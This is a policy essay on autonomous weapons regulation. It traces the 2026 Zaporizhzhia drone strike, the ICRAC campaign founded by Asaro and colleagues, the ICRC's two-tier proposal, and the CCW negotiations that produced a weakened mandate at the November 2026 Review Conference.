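So a human chose the station, and if the drone had no link, nobody could approve or stop the last step. The evidence comes from one side in the war. The reporters photographed Nvidia modules from two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model from the pictures, but the article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. It is also unclear how wide an area the software could search. If it could only choose an aim point within the station, the human had selected the target, and the drone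 was closer to a guided missile than to an aircraft that patrols a road looking for trucks.

The software in this case seems to have failed at flying the drone, whereas the usual fear about autonomous weapons is that they will fail to tell civilians from soldiers. A petrol station is a civilian object unless an army is using it, so the most serious error may have been the human decision to send an armed drone there.

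Kateryna Bondar, whose report described the V2U, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Three days earlier, Zakharchenko (2026) had warned in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that conventional drone detectors might miss the new Molniyas, presumably because many detectors rely on radio signals. Ukraine says Russia has tested such drones over the city since May. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said Ukrainian forces were running their own tests in Crimea, where nobody has reported deaths from them.

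Anderson and Waxman foresaw that jamming would lead designers to cut the link, and that Russia, China or another state might field a weapon unable to take account of civilians. However, nothing in this case supports their hope that autonomy would protect civilians. Asaro can still say that states choose whether to adopt these weapons, and he did argue that a ban could follow their first use. He also hoped that a ban would hurt manufacturers' profits, but lost profits would matter less here, because Nvidia says it does not sell these computers in Russia and cannot track resales, and Bondar describes Russian drone projects that began with volunteers and civilian engineers working at "garage" level.

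US policy also leaves the option open. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that the American AI company Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk. Pentagon officials said they did not want to use AI for weapons without human involvement, so the dispute is not evidence that they were building any. But they rejected a supplier's limits that went beyond the law, and US law does not prohibit autonomous weapons. Anthropic objected that current models are too unreliable for the task. Better models could resolve that objection, but Asaro's would remain.

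### Two tiers instead of one rule

Asaro had earlier called for a human decision in every use of lethal force, but by 13 May 2025, when he spoke at the UN for ICRAC, he supported a two-tier approach that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. For objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, he now considered a human on the loop enough.

The words "by nature" exclude objects that are military only because of how someone is using them. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use. An autonomous weapon assigned the bus as a target in the morning might destroy it in the afternoon, when it is full of civilians. This risk is much lower for tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC wants a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target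 people, because it can hardly imagine a realistic combat situation in which they would not endanger civilians, the wounded or soldiers trying to surrender. It also thinks police and armed groups might acquire them.

This concedes ground on the moral question but considerably improves the treaty's design. Missile defence no longer needs a special exemption, and inspectors can examine the target profile, the description that the software compares with what its sensors detect. Ukrainian experts did roughly this when they read the code from the drone in Zaporizhzhia. Encryption or a software update could defeat such a check, but checking a target profile is easier than finding out how carefully an operator thought.

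The new position is also closer to the one Asaro's opponents hold. In 2013 Anderson and Waxman mentioned a possible protocol that would presume some automation acceptable where machines fight machines at sea with few civilians present. They wanted informal standards first, and they rejected the idea that a machine's decision to kill is always wrong, so they would still oppose the prohibition on targeting people.

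The drone in Zaporizhzhia shows why the second tier needs the limit to objects that are military by nature. It was looking for propane tanks, so the limit would have covered it, but a ban on targeting people would not. The July 2026 draft from the UN expert group on these weapons contained neither provision, although earlier drafts had included the limit. The ICRC called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations but asked the group to add both. The draft did prohibit weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. That prohibition might cover a drone like this one, but only after an argument about what its operators could have anticipated.

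### Testing, reliability and escalation

Asaro also delivered ICRAC's *Statement on Technical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025) on the same day. ICRAC argues that the tools to verify AI weapons do not yet exist and may never. Suitable training data are hard to collect in a war zone, and each substantial update can damage something that worked before, so testing has to start again.

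This is hard to reconcile with the statement on ethics. If nobody can verify that software recognises tanks reliably, nobody can responsibly let it attack them, and no weapon would qualify for the regulated tier for now. The ICRC takes a more achievable position, which is to keep the draft's requirements for tests in realistic and varied conditions and for adequate predictability and reliability. Those requirements assume that testing can be useful even if it doesn't amount to proof.

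The events of 2026 weakly support ICRAC's position on reliability. One drone hit the wrong place and several others failed to explode, but drones with human pilots also miss, and these incidents give no failure rate to compare. Russia's apparent willingness to test such drones over an inhabited city is stronger evidence, because it suggests that an army at war might not wait for test results even if good test methods existed. ICRAC's warning that generative AI gives false but convincing output applies less to this drone, whose software apparently only had to navigate and recognise certain objects.

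ICRAC also fears that a sensor error could set off an attack, or widen a limited conflict, before any leader had decided to do so. In 2012 Asaro compared this danger to the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading systems worsened a fall of about 1,000 points, or 9%, in the Dow Jones. Rival weapons that react to each other could escalate in a similar way, and an exchange of missiles, unlike a market fall, cannot be reversed. The mechanism is plausible, but the strikes on Zaporizhzhia came in the fifth year of a full-scale war, so they are poor evidence on whether autonomous weapons would turn a crisis into a full-scale war.

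## From a meeting in Sheffield to the treaty talks of 2026: ICRAC and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

Asaro was already campaigning when he published the 2012 article. In September 2009 he met Robert Sparrow, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the roboticist Noel Sharkey in Sheffield, England. The four academics had read one another's papers and found that they shared a concern about armed robots. Altmann, Asaro and colleagues recall in *Armed military robots* (2013) that American military plans had included autonomous weapons since the early 2000s, and that governments had held no international discussion of them. The four founded ICRAC to start such a discussion.

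### Five proposals and a divided workshop

ICRAC's short *Mission Statement* (2009) calls for arms control talks and makes five proposals for what they should consider. The talks should examine whether robots make it easier to start a war, and consider a ban on armed autonomous systems, since "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". They should also consider limits on the range and weapons of remotely controlled systems, and on deployments that threaten other states. The other two proposals would keep nuclear weapons off unmanned systems and robot weapons out of space.

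Only the proposed ban on autonomous systems contains the principle that Asaro later defended. The other proposals are mainly about keeping the peace between states, and most would apply even if a person made every decision to fire. All four founders issued the statement together, so it is not evidence that the principle was Asaro's own idea.

The Register, a British technology news site, ridiculed the group in its early days. The subject was easy to ridicule, and Altmann and colleagues conceded in 2013 that writers on military robots have trouble separating fact from science fiction.

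In autumn 2010 ICRAC held a workshop in Berlin (in October according to the resulting statement, in September according to the founders' later account). The participants passed a longer text by majority vote, and 21 people, including Asaro, signed it. Others disagreed about the wording, the ethics or the political strategy, and some could not vote because of the institutions they worked for.

The signatories wanted at least one person to be personally responsible and legally accountable for every decision to use force. This included force that injures or incapacitates as well as force that kills, and the decision to start a battle or a war. They allowed exceptions where automation has long been customary, or where it is needed to protect human life from an immediate threat. These exceptions provide a ground for exempting missile defence that Asaro's 2012 article lacks. The signatories refused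 to exempt robots that need to act alone to defend themselves, and welcomed the prospect that such robots would fight less well.

The Berlin statement also called for a minimum size for remotely operated weapons and for limits on their number, range, payload and endurance. The later campaign did not adopt these demands. They would have restricted the small piloted drones that now do much of the killing in Ukraine and that a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover.

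The people who signed the Berlin text did not all agree on strategy. Two of them, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, wrote in a 2013 journal issue edited by ICRAC's founders that they expected arms control treaties to be extremely difficult to negotiate. As a first step, they suggested that the US president issue an order limiting what American weapons may do on their own.

### From four scholars to a coalition

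Larger organisations approached ICRAC's founders. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British group, did so early on, having worked on the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch followed in February 2012. That October the three groups met in New York with a Dutch peace organisation, the Nobel Women's Initiative and Pugwash, an association of scientists concerned with disarmament. They decided to campaign for a treaty.

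In November 2012 Human Rights Watch published a report, *Losing Humanity*, and three days later the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons. Altmann and colleagues describe it as a directive for developing such weapons, but it also required designs that leave people "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The coalition launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots from the British Parliament on 23 April 2013, with ICRAC as a co-founding member. At the end of May Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful executions, asked all states to suspend the testing, production and use of these weapons until they had agreed on rules.

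A coalition, a Pentagon policy and a UN report all appeared within about half a year, so nobody can say how much of the new attention ICRAC caused. Its founders had raised the issue early, and their partners brought most of the experience in getting governments to sign treaties.

Asaro's part is easier to document than the effect it had. He was ICRAC's vice-chair by 2012, according to the byline of his article. By September 2025, ICRAC's leadership page listed him as chair and as one of three members who liaise with the campaign. He has spoken for the campaign in the press and at the UN, and in 2013 he was in contact with the Japanese government on its behalf.

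Japan's later position shows how hard it is to measure the effect of such work. In 2024 Japan told the UN that it did not intend to develop lethal weapons that operate without human involvement, and that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. But it wanted "effective rules" rather than legally binding ones, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a news report based on UN documents. Japan's view of responsibility is close to Asaro's, but many other people had pressed the same point in the intervening eleven years. Neither he nor anyone else in the campaign had yet persuaded Japan to support a binding treaty.

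### Why one state can stop a treaty

Governments took up the subject in the CCW, a 1980 convention to which states add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. Campaigners often cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, because it banned a weapon before armies had used it. A protocol binds only the states that join it. The convention has 128 parties, and the laser protocol had 111 in May 2026.

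The parties to the CCW decide by consensus, so one party can block negotiations on a protocol that the other 127 want, without having to convince any of them. But any agreement they reach has the consent of the main military powers, which is why some governments prefer the CCW to a forum that could outvote them.

In May 2014, 87 countries attended the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons. In *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission*, Noel Sharkey (2014) reports that he debated Ronald Arkin there on whether machines could comply with IHL, while Asaro spoke about the morality of keeping humans in control of the decision to kill. Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan called for a ban. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain were among those that stressed meaningful human control. The United States spoke of "appropriate" human involvement, which echoed its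 2012 directive. The Czech Republic and Israel saw some advantages in the weapons.

In 2009 ICRAC had asked for an international discussion, and now it had one, so Sharkey could fairly say that the group had achieved the first part of its mission. But the governments themselves decided to hold the meeting, and none of the five that wanted a ban was a leading developer of the technology.

### Ten years of drafting

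In 2016 the parties set up the GGE to continue the work more formally. In 2023 they told it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The wording let states that wanted a treaty and states that wanted voluntary guidelines work on the same text without deciding which it would be.

Supporters of a treaty also turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution. In May 2025, 96 states attended consultations in New York, where Asaro delivered ICRAC's statements on ethics and on technical problems. Later that year the Assembly called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

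Support for negotiations also grew in the CCW. In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 states, told the GGE that its draft was already a sufficient basis for negotiations. By November 44 states backed the statement, and they submitted it as a paper to the annual meeting of the parties. That meeting skipped its general debate and lasted 31 minutes, according to the *CCW Report*, a newsletter from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

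Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) put the total at 76 states by September 2026, 70 of them parties to the convention. The research group, which is part of the campaign, also lists 130 states that have at some time favoured a binding instrument. The figure of 76 is the better guide to how many states were ready to start negotiating, because those states had endorsed negotiations on a particular text.

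On 25 August 2026, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, warned in a joint appeal that the world was close to "a moral red line: The autonomous targeting of humans by machines". Keaten (2026) notes in *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* that they did not ask for a blanket ban. Their language is close to Asaro's, but it concerns people as targets, as in the ICRC's two-tier approach. The two institutions can also reach governments in a way that a committee of scholars cannot.

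The GGE adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. According to 日本時事新聞, the report covers weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention, but excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and time. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia might fall outside this definition if choosing the petrol station and the time of the strike counts as such a decision. Under the report, states should operate the weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit the types of target, the duration and the area, and be able to switch a weapon off where feasible. They should also guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

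The report states that responsibility for using a weapon cannot pass to a machine. The text, which Russia and the United States both accepted, therefore includes Asaro's premise about responsible agents but not his conclusion that machines may not make the decision. There is no sign that the premise came from him, and armies have their own reasons for holding commanders responsible. The ICRC complained that the experts had merely restated general principles of IHL. The final text even omitted the prohibition on weapons with unpredictable effects, which was in the July draft and had broad support.

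### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties met in Geneva on 16 November for their five-yearly Review Conference, where they had to decide what should follow the GGE's mandate, which was about to expire. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

The United States had argued in a paper of 4 November that a non-binding text would be best, because governments could revise it as technology and military practice changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Ratification is slow, but the need for revision is a weak reason to avoid a treaty, because states can amend treaties, as they did with the CCW's protocol on mines in 1996.

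Russia has long maintained in these talks that existing law is sufficient. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the head of Russia's delegation in Geneva said Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations. Activists there suspected that Russia and the United States mainly wanted to develop the technology without restrictions.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for a draft protocol within a year. They argued that states should settle the remaining disputes while negotiating, rather than discuss them all again first. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, ABC News, 2026).

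More states backed a compromise that would have allowed two years. The table compares the three proposals with what the conference decided.

| | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Compromise proposal | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
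| Decision adopted | An instrument whose legal nature stays open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Halfway through the week, the campaign counted 98 supporting states (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). A Reuters report that The News International carried, *'Killer robots'* (2026), puts the number at around 100, with Russia, the United States and Israel among the opponents.

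Løvold describes how the supporters gave way on the last night. By Friday afternoon a "framework protocol" had replaced the protocol, though hardly anyone seemed to know what a framework protocol was. Later versions dropped the word "framework", then referred to an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

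Løvold publishes with Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and these talks took place behind closed doors, but other sources support the main points. Reuters also reported that Russian opposition weakened the outcome and that negotiators spent hours on a handful of words. The Associated Press confirmed that states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. According to 日本時事新聞's summary of the conference's final document, the experts are to carry out that task and recommend whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol. The document does not name the states that objected.

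The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the decision "a significant step forward" in a release (quoted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots spoke of a "watered-down mandate".

There was some progress, since the experts now have to write the instrument itself and not just elements for one. The loss of the word "negotiate" probably matters less than the campaign's reaction suggests. Even with a mandate to negotiate, the parties would have needed consensus to adopt a protocol, and Russia could have blocked it at the end. Losing the reference to a protocol did more damage, because opponents can now argue separately against making the instrument binding, before anyone discusses its content.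 The phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" is also gone, so supporters of the two-tier approach have to argue again that the text should contain prohibitions and restrictions at all.

Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got what they wanted. This is truer of Russia than of the United States, which had asked for five years and an explicitly non-binding text but got two years and no decision on whether the text would be binding.

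Asaro's role that week is unclear from these accounts. Løvold quotes one ICRAC officer, vice-chair Elke Schwarz, who said the outcome raised doubts about whether the negotiating framework was viable.

### Ways around the veto

Article 8 of the CCW lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol, a route that Stop Killer Robots (2026) described in a briefing before the Review Conference. A majority of the 128 parties is 65, and 70 had already endorsed negotiations on the GGE's draft, only five more than needed. But those states had endorsed negotiations within the CCW and had not promised to override Russia and the United States. It is also unclear from the article whether such a conference could adopt a protocol over objections.

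States could instead negotiate outside the convention, as they did on landmines and cluster munitions, or ask the General Assembly to start talks. Talks have much more support there. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to urge the CCW's parties to start negotiations. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained.

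But those votes were for negotiations in the CCW, and some of the 163 might not follow the campaign to another forum. A treaty made without Russia, the United States and China would also leave their weapons unregulated unless they later joined, so its effect on them would depend on the kind of outside pressure that Asaro attributes to the landmine ban. Governments that want the major powers in any agreement have their next chance at the GGE's session on 1 March 2027, the first of four weeks of meetings before its report is due.
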